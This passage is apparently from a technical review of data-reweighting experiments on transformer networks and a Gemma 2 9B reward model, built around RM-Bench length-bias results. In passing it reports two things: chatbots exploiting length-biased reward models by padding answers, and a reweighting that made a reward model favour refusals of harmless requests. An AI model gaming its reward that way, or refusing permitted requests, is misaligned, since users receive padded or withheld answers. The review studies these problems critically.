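| Almost nested | 36,600 | 18,300, twice each | rises from about 0.5% to 37% |
| Almost equal | 67,100 | 19,000, four times each | rises from about 3.7% to 71% |

The true strings stayed the same. Both rules give the right answer for every added string, so none of the additions is direct evidence for one rule over the other.

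### How the LLCs moved

Wang and Murfet then estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original three-layer networks on all three datasets. As predicted, almost nested strings substantially raised the LLC of networks with high out-of-distribution accuracy and hardly changed it for those that count.

Almost equal strings lowered the LLC of all the networks, and lowered it far more in those that follow nesting. The researchers had predicted that these strings would raise the LLC of the equal-count networks. They correctly predicted that the difference between the two solutions would move in favour of nesting, but not how the LLC of each solution would change.

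They suggest that the intervention may have been too large for a first-order formula. This is plausible, since the added strings make up more than a third of the almost equal dataset. But the first-order theory may also predict the observed pattern, because they chose the strings by the gap between their two susceptibilities. A string with a susceptibility of −3 for nesting and −1 for equal counts has a gap of +2, which favours nesting, yet extra weight on it lowers both averages. Since susceptibilities are additive, one could check this by subtracting the average susceptibility of the removed strings from that of the added strings for each solution. If the result is negative for both, we don't need the size of the intervention to explain the failure.

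The comparison is also between two different quantities, because a susceptibility keeps the original loss as its observable, while the new LLC estimates use the loss on the new dataset. For example, data that increase the curvature of a quadratic loss have a negative susceptibility but can raise the LLC estimate. With the sampler's settings of nβ = 100 and a localisation strength of 500, a quadratic direction contributes about 0.08 to the estimate if its curvature is 1 and about 0.19 if it is 3. The measured shifts, including the one that matched the prediction, may therefore partly reflect changes in curvature rather than in degeneracy.

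The two solutions also may not have equal loss on the new data. Almost nested strings make up only about 0.25 per cent of the original training set, so a network could misclassify all of them and still be more than 99 per cent accurate. If the nesting networks did worse on these strings, the new dataset would raise their free energy through the loss term as well as the LLC term. Comparing the two groups' losses on almost nested strings would settle this without posterior sampling.

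### Retraining on the changed data

For each dataset, Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks, combining ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders.

| Training set | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 | most networks count, some follow nesting |
| Almost nested | 0.004 | all 100 networks count |
| Almost equal | 0.497 | more networks score high |

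Both changes moved the mean in the predicted direction. Adding almost nested strings made nesting disappear completely, even though those strings fit both rules, so the data clearly changed the outcome.

The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 is less certain. If the 100 networks in each group were independent, the difference would be at least 2.7 standard errors, even with the widest possible spread of scores. But networks that share starting weights or a data order may resemble each other, which would make the real uncertainty larger. Wang and Murfet say the effect is weaker because almost equal strings were already about seven times as common as almost nested ones, which leaves less to gain from adding more.

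A change in the mean score also doesn't show whether the data changed which rule a network ends up using or only how quickly the network learns it. Nesting usually develops late, so a dataset that only delayed it would still lower the score of networks trained for a fixed number of passes. Training longer on each dataset would separate the two effects.

### Simpler explanations

The recipe for almost equal strings may create a shortcut. At every step, the path must have spent at least as many steps below zero as above. If Wang and Murfet applied this condition as written, every such string would begin with a closing bracket. About 85 per cent of the false strings in the new dataset would then begin that way, compared with half in the original.

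A network could therefore learn to count and to reject any string that starts with a closing bracket. This would fit all the training data and score about 0.55 on the excluded strings without checking nesting in general. Li and colleagues did not find the first-symbol rule in fully trained two- or three-layer networks, but they trained on the original data, where the first symbol is less informative. The mean of 0.497 could come from networks that follow nesting, networks that use this shortcut, or a mixture. Separately scoring the excluded strings that start with an opening bracket, such as `())(`, would distinguish these possibilities.

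The same shortcut could contribute to the other result. Almost nested strings other than `))` begin with an opening bracket, so adding them makes the first symbol less useful and may make a network more likely to rely on counting.

A more general account is based on how clearly each string breaks each rule. In an almost equal string, the path is below zero at most positions, but the counts differ by only two, the smallest difference possible for unequal counts in a string of even length. Many such strings make counting harder and checking the order more useful. In an almost nested string, the path goes below zero only at the last two positions, so checking the order helps little. Every network must still learn to count accurately, because the path of a string with too many opening brackets, such as `((()`, may never go below zero. A network that counts accurately already fits the whole training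 set, so checking the order gives no further benefit.

This account predicts both results without using a posterior or an LLC. But it is easier to construct after seeing the results, and Wang and Murfet found the two kinds of string without starting from such an account. The retraining results show that their selection procedure works on this task, but they don't show that degeneracy is the reason.

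Two comparisons would test whether degeneracy matters. One would select strings by the difference in average loss between nesting and counting networks and build datasets of the same size from them. The other would use influence functions to estimate how each training string affects the answers on the excluded strings. If either method selected the same strings, the susceptibilities would add little to the choice of data. It would also help to retrain on strings for which the LLC account and the account based on clear violations predict opposite outcomes.

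### A split that the posterior does not explain

The original data pose a different problem for the posterior account, because networks with the same architecture split between the two rules. With 200,000 training strings and equal losses, an LLC difference of 1 gives odds of about 200,000 to 1, ignoring constant factors. For the odds to be as even as 2 to 1, the LLCs would have to differ by less than about 0.06. Such a near-tie is possible, but starting weights and data order have large effects, which suggests a simpler explanation, that gradient descent often stays with whichever solution it reaches first. Changing the data could then affect which rule networks learn by making one solution easier to reach, whatever its posterior probability.

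Data composition doesn't fully determine the outcome either. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) studied a similar task, turning English statements into questions. Some training runs settled on one rule while others kept switching between two rules, although training loss was stable in both cases. With some random seeds, training failed to settle on a rule whatever the mix of training data.

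### Finding networks that follow each rule

Wang and Murfet emphasise that they steered the networks using only data that both rules classify identically. But to compute the gap, they needed networks that already followed one rule or the other, which they identified by how the networks classified the excluded strings. Anyone who has those strings and knows the right answers could add them to the training set instead.

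Li and colleagues show that researchers can partly tell which rule a network follows from its behaviour on training data alone. They looked for attention heads that, at the end of a string, separate the positions below zero from the others. Among two- and three-layer networks with such a head on training-distribution strings, 96 per cent scored above 0.5 on the excluded strings. However, about a third of the networks that scored above 0.5 had no such head. A predictor based on the heads scored 0.73 at ranking networks with combinations of depth and weight decay it had not been fitted on, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A predictor based only on depth, width and weight decay scored 0.54.

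A network that has such a head does not necessarily use it to check nesting. Li and colleagues identified one type of head by its behaviour on the excluded strings. Forcing these heads to attend uniformly made the networks reject more of those strings, so the heads work against the nesting check even though they accompany it.

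## Reducing length bias in a 9-billion-parameter reward model

The copying and bracket experiments used small networks, and they used the computed weights only to guide changes to the data. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues used the computed weights directly to train a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They wanted to stop it from scoring answers higher merely because they are long.

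### Reward models, preference pairs and RM-Bench

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, adjusting the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The reward model itself learns from preference pairs, each of which contains a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. If the chosen response scores r⁺ and the rejected one r⁻, the loss on the pair is

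−log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and approaches zero as the chosen response's lead grows.

Singhal and colleagues reported in 2024 that the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs in open preference datasets. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by favouring longer responses. They found that reward models' scores correlate strongly with length, even though the imbalance in the data is mild. A chatbot trained on such scores can raise them by padding its answers.

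*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that separates style from correctness. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model scored a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66.

The benchmark has 1,327 prompts on chat, code, maths and safety. Each prompt comes with a correct and a wrong response, and each response is written in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing each correct version with each wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt, in three groups.

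| Correct response | Wrong response short | Wrong response long | Wrong response long, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Long | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Long, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the correct response has the higher score. A reward model that favours length does well on Easy and badly on Hard. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues tested scored below 50 per cent on Hard, worse than random guessing.

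### From benchmark losses to training weights

Wang and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google, as a reward model on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public set of preference pairs. They excluded 2,504 pairs whose two responses became identical when truncated, which left 74,508.

Their observables are the average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard comparisons. The susceptibility matrix has three rows, one for each observable, and 74,508 columns. They estimated its entries from 400 networks sampled around the trained one with the RMSProp version of SGLD.

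The target was (2, −1, −2), meaning a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on Normal and Hard. Raising the Easy loss on purpose makes sense because favouring length helps on Easy, so a network that stops doing so should get worse there. The patterning formula from the copying experiment turns the target dμ into a weight for each training pair j:

ρ_j = 1 + α(χ†dμ)_j.

The strength α was 250. The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, and 5.3 per cent of them were negative.

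Training can't use negative weights directly, because the network could then lower the total loss without limit by giving the rejected response an ever larger lead. For pairs with negative weights, Wang and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses and used the absolute value of the weight. They call this a heuristic, since it changes the size of each pair's gradient. If the originally chosen response leads by f, the swap multiplies the intended gradient by e^f. The gradient is 7.4 times as large as intended at a lead of 2, and 0.14 times as large at a lead of −2. The swap therefore overcorrects most on pairs where the network strongly favours the originally chosen response.

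They then trained new reward models from Gemma 2 9B on the weighted pairs, using five random seeds, and compared them with five models trained on the unweighted pairs.

### Less bias at equal accuracy

The table gives accuracies in per cent, with the change in percentage points in parentheses. RewardBench 2 is a second benchmark with different prompts. The last row uses a more detailed target, explained below.

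| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 (−14.0) | 69.1 (−1.5) | 56.6 (+14.2) | 66.4 (−0.4) | 76.0 (−1.4) |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 (−5.6) | 71.2 (+0.6) | 52.6 (+10.2) | 68.6 (+1.7) | 73.1 (−4.3) |

The gains on Hard each have a standard error of 1.2 points, so they are well outside the variation between seeds. With the three-loss target, however, the gain on Hard is almost exactly equal to the drop on Easy.

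As a rough model, suppose the difference between two responses' scores is a quality difference, normally distributed with standard deviation 1, plus a fixed style bonus for the more elaborate response. The Easy and Hard accuracies then correspond to a bonus that fell from about 0.67 to 0.23 after the reweighting and a mean quality difference that fell from 0.48 to 0.40. In this model, the reweighting removed about two-thirds of the style bonus but did not make the network better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

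A reward model with less bias can be more useful even at equal accuracy, because a chatbot trained with it gains less by exploiting that bias. Liu and colleagues compared chatbots trained with four reward models and found less style bias in those whose reward model had higher Hard accuracy on chat. Wang and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their reward models, so they did not test for this benefit.

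Better data can improve accuracy as well as reduce bias. Wang and colleagues quote results for Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models whose developers selected 26 million preference pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version reaches 97.0 per cent on Easy, 95.0 on Normal and 86.5 on Hard. Reweighting needs no new preference pairs, but these results suggest that it isn't a substitute for better data.

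The averages also hide large differences between kinds of prompt.

| Prompts | Easy, three losses | Hard, three losses | Easy, fifteen losses | Hard, fifteen losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Maths | −11.4 | +13.7 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | −6.3 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Safe requests that sound harmful | −44.1 | +14.2 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

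With the three-loss target, the gap between Easy and Hard disappeared for chat but did not change for code, where Hard accuracy stayed at 29 per cent. The largest change, on safe requests that sound harmful, was unwanted.

### Why accuracy fell on safe requests

In one of these requests, a user asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. The correct response explains how, and the wrong one is a refusal. The reweighting reversed the bias on such requests. Hard accuracy, measured where the helpful answer is the plainer one, rose from 74.9 to 89.1 per cent, while Normal accuracy fell from 92.2 to 75.4 and Easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2.

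Refusals tend to be short, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the correction for length had also taught the network to favour refusals. They searched the training pairs for phrases such as "I cannot help" and compared the weights of pairs in which only the rejected response was a refusal.

| Training pairs | Number | Mean weight | Share with negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 74,508 | 0.97 | 5.3% |
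| Rejected refusal, chosen response more than twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 | 27.3% |
| Rejected refusal, chosen response one to two times as long | 587 | 0.67 | 19.8% |
| Rejected refusal, chosen response no longer | 767 | 1.07 | 2.6% |

The 2,112 pairs in the second row have the same form as the benchmark's safe requests. In one, a fiction writer asks how two characters could safely put out a campfire. The chosen response explains how, and the rejected one refuses. Nearly all the pairs come from the harmless prompts in WildGuard, a safety dataset. Because 27.3 per cent of the pairs had negative weights, the label swap trained the new network to score the refusal higher in about 580 of them.

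Length accounts for about 60 per cent of the fall in mean weight from 0.97 to 0.27, and the rest is specific to refusals. Among 10,153 pairs in which the chosen response was more than twice as long as a rejected response that was not a refusal, the mean weight was 0.56.

To test the diagnosis, Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained five more networks. Easy accuracy on safe requests then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and Normal accuracy by 4.5 instead of 16.8. Overall, Hard accuracy rose by 14.6 points, and the drop on RewardBench 2 was still 1.4. So less than 3 per cent of the training pairs caused about 70 per cent of the Easy drop on safe requests, and resetting their weights did not weaken the intended effect.

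This is good causal evidence, because the researchers changed the suspected pairs and retrained. A control that reset 2,112 other pairs with similar lengths would show how much of the recovery is specific to refusals. The researchers found the group by reasoning about length, and only then used the weights to confirm their suspicion and identify what to repair.

### Fifteen losses instead of three

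A single Easy loss can't distinguish a long answer to a chat question from a long answer that correctly replaces a refusal. Wang and colleagues therefore split each of the three losses by the five kinds of prompt, which gives fifteen observables. For each kind of prompt, the new target raises the Easy loss and lowers the Hard loss by the same amount, and leaves the Normal loss unchanged.

The fifteen-loss target almost removed the problem with safe requests and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points. But it gained less on Hard, and the drop on RewardBench 2 tripled to 4.3 points. Simply resetting the 2,112 pairs gave a larger gain on Hard with a third of that drop. The fifteen-loss target also required more extreme weights, 18.1 per cent of which were negative.

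Pairs from a collection called Magpie Ultra, which make up about 30 per cent of the training pairs, may help to explain the lost accuracy on RewardBench 2. An instruction-tuned model wrote the chosen responses in this collection, and a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions, wrote the rejected ones. Giving these pairs more weight lowers most of the benchmark losses, so they are useful training data. But it lowers the Easy losses most, and the target requires higher Easy losses, so the formula gave these pairs less weight. Nobody has tested whether restoring their weights would recover the lost accuracy.

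As one would hope, the formula gave more weight than average to the pairs in another collection, OffsetBias, which were designed to counteract style bias. The calculation used no information about where a pair came from.

### Comparison with SteerRM and with length alone

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) reduced style bias without retraining. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They generated 500 pairs of responses with the same content, one with Markdown and one without, and found the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting. They then set those features to zero while the reward model scored new responses. Across six reward models based on Llama, Hard accuracy rose by 7.3 points on average and Easy accuracy fell by 5.1.

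Wang and colleagues compare their 14.2-point gain with a gain of 13.2 points, which they give as SteerRM's largest. The 13.2-point gain comes from a version of SteerRM that uses examples from RM-Bench itself to find its features. But Sun and colleagues also report larger gains from applying one reward model's features to others. On a model called URM, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points, Easy accuracy fell by 11.2 and overall accuracy rose by 0.6. On another, Hard accuracy rose by 28.4 points but overall accuracy fell by 6.5. The base models differ, so these figures don't show that either method is better. Patterning also takes far more computation. The susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors, and each new target requires retraining.

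The two methods may act on different parts of the bias. SteerRM targets formatting, whereas the three-loss patterning weights hardly depend on formatting when the two responses in a pair have similar lengths. Of the surface features, the weights correlate most strongly with the difference in word count (−0.23).

Wang and colleagues tested whether reweighting by length alone would work as well. In a single run, they used weights that fall linearly as the chosen response gets longer relative to the rejected one, and left pairs with extreme length differences at weight 1. Hard accuracy rose by 30.0 points, but Easy accuracy fell by 41.3 and the RewardBench 2 score fell by 9.4. The network now did better on Hard than on Easy, so it had come to favour short answers.

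The overshoot mainly shows that this baseline was too strong. A straight line fitted to the patterning weights falls by about 0.13 per standard deviation of extra length, whereas the baseline's weights fall by about 2.5, 19 times as steeply. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a tuned version might achieve a better balance. The fifteen-loss target is better evidence against a pure length effect, because its weights have almost no linear correlation with length but still raise Hard accuracy by 10.2 points.

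### Using the weights on other networks

Each weight is assigned to a training pair, so the same weights can be used to train a different network. Wang and colleagues did this with two other sizes of Gemma 2 and with Llama 3.1 8B, without computing new susceptibilities. The table gives changes in percentage points, averaged over five seeds.

| Network | Easy, three losses | Hard, three losses | RewardBench 2, three losses | Hard, fifteen losses |
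|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −17.7 | +16.0 | −3.2 | +8.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B (source of the weights) | −14.0 | +14.2 | −1.4 | +10.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −16.0 | +13.6 | −2.2 | +6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.1 | +2.8 | −0.6 | +1.9 |

Within the Gemma family, the three-loss weights worked about as well on the other networks as on the one they came from. Researchers could therefore compute weights on a smaller network and use them to train a larger one.

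On Llama, both Hard gains are less than two standard errors from zero, although Llama started with a similar gap between Easy and Hard. If the weights had only removed the link between length and preference from the data, we would expect Llama to become less biased too. The weights may therefore depend on how Gemma represents and learns from these pairs. Differences in training could also matter, since Llama's learning rate was five times that of Gemma 2 9B. Computing weights on Llama itself would help separate the two explanations.

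### A benchmark that sets the target and scores the result

The same RM-Bench prompts define the target and measure the improvement. The network never trains on these prompts, which affect the weights only through a few average losses, so the network is unlikely to have memorised individual answers. But the weights could still fit GPT-4o's particular way of making a response longer, because GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's versions of each response. Wang and colleagues could test this by computing the weights from half of the prompts and measuring accuracy on the other half. A different benchmark for length bias would be a stronger test.

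RewardBench 2 does not fill this gap. Its prompts are independent of the target, but Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the target and the strength α, so its scores may be somewhat inflated. They also report only its average accuracy, which measures side effects rather than length bias.

Another target from the same search, (4, −1, −2) with α = 100, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 6.8, with almost no change on RewardBench 2 (−0.2). The headline result is therefore one of a range of possible trade-offs between Hard accuracy and other abilities.

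The reweighting was also far too large for a first-order formula. To first order, it should change the three average losses by αβ times the target. With nβ = 300 and 74,508 pairs, αβ is about 1, so the prescribed changes are about +2 for Easy, −1 for Normal and −2 for Hard. A loss can't be negative, so the Hard loss could fall by 2 only if it started above 2, which is almost three times its value when all scores are equal. Wang and colleagues say that the prescribed changes are comparable in size to the losses, and they rely on the formula only for the direction of the reweighting. Easy and Hard accuracy moved in the intended directions. Normal accuracy fell slightly, although the target was a lower Normal loss.

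### How inversion amplifies errors

Even the direction depends on inverting a matrix of noisy estimates. The pseudo-inverse divides each mode of the matrix by its strength σ, as the copying experiment showed. Elliott and Murfet point out that an error of size δ in σ produces an error of about δ/σ² in the result, so the same δ produces an error about a hundred times as large when σ is 0.1 as when it is 1.

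The worst case is a mode whose true strength is zero. The exact pseudo-inverse sets such a mode to zero, but if noise gives it an estimated strength of 0.01, the formula multiplies it by 100. Tuning α can't fix this because α scales all modes by the same factor.

Ridge regularisation replaces the factor 1/σ with σ/(σ² + κ), where κ is a small positive constant. The table compares the two for κ = 0.01.

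| Estimated strength σ | Pseudo-inverse factor | Ridge factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The strong mode hardly changes, and the factor never exceeds 1/(2√κ), which is 5 here. The factor also changes smoothly near zero, so a small error can no longer turn an absent mode into the dominant one. For a fixed κ, Elliott and Murfet's convergence theorem for the estimated matrix then extends to its regularised inverse.

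Ridge regularisation introduces a systematic error in the weak modes. For a mode with σ = 0.1, the ridge factor is half the exact one, so the reweighting produces only half the intended change. Ridge regularisation also doesn't correct errors in the susceptibilities, including any bias from SGLD.

Wang and colleagues used the ordinary pseudo-inverse and did not test whether regularisation would change their results. They do not report the strengths of the modes, so it is unclear how much amplified noise affects the weights. One could check this directly by splitting the sampled networks into two halves, computing the weights from each half, and comparing the two sets.

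### Whether influence functions would do as well

The network did not train on RM-Bench, so the benchmark loss generally has a non-zero gradient at the trained weights, unlike the excess loss. At a non-degenerate minimum, the benchmark loss's susceptibility is therefore, to leading order, the classical influence function divided by nβ.

The sampler's settings make the two methods even more similar. For a quadratic loss, an undamped influence function divides each axis's contribution by its curvature c. Wang and colleagues used nβ = 300 and a localisation strength of 50,000, so their local posterior divides it by c + 167. An axis of curvature 0.01 then counts almost the same as one of curvature 1. Researchers who apply influence functions to large networks usually add a similar constant, called damping, to make the Hessian invertible. Where the curvature is far below 167, both methods reduce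 to little more than the dot product of the benchmark loss gradient and the training pair's gradient.

The covariance may still contain information that these gradients miss. The pull towards the trained network limits each weight's standard deviation to at most 0.0045. That is small for one weight, but nine billion weights vary at once, and the second-order terms could add up.

Wang and colleagues do not compare their weights with weights based on influence functions, although they cite Min and colleagues (2025), who applied influence functions to reward models. A first comparison could replace each susceptibility with minus the dot product of the two gradients, keep the same target, and retrain. This would take much less compute, because computing a gradient takes about as much as three evaluations of the loss, whereas the susceptibilities required 400 evaluations for every training pair.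 If the gradient-based weights reduced the bias equally well, the result would be evidence for reweighting data by influence, but not for any special role of degenerate geometry.
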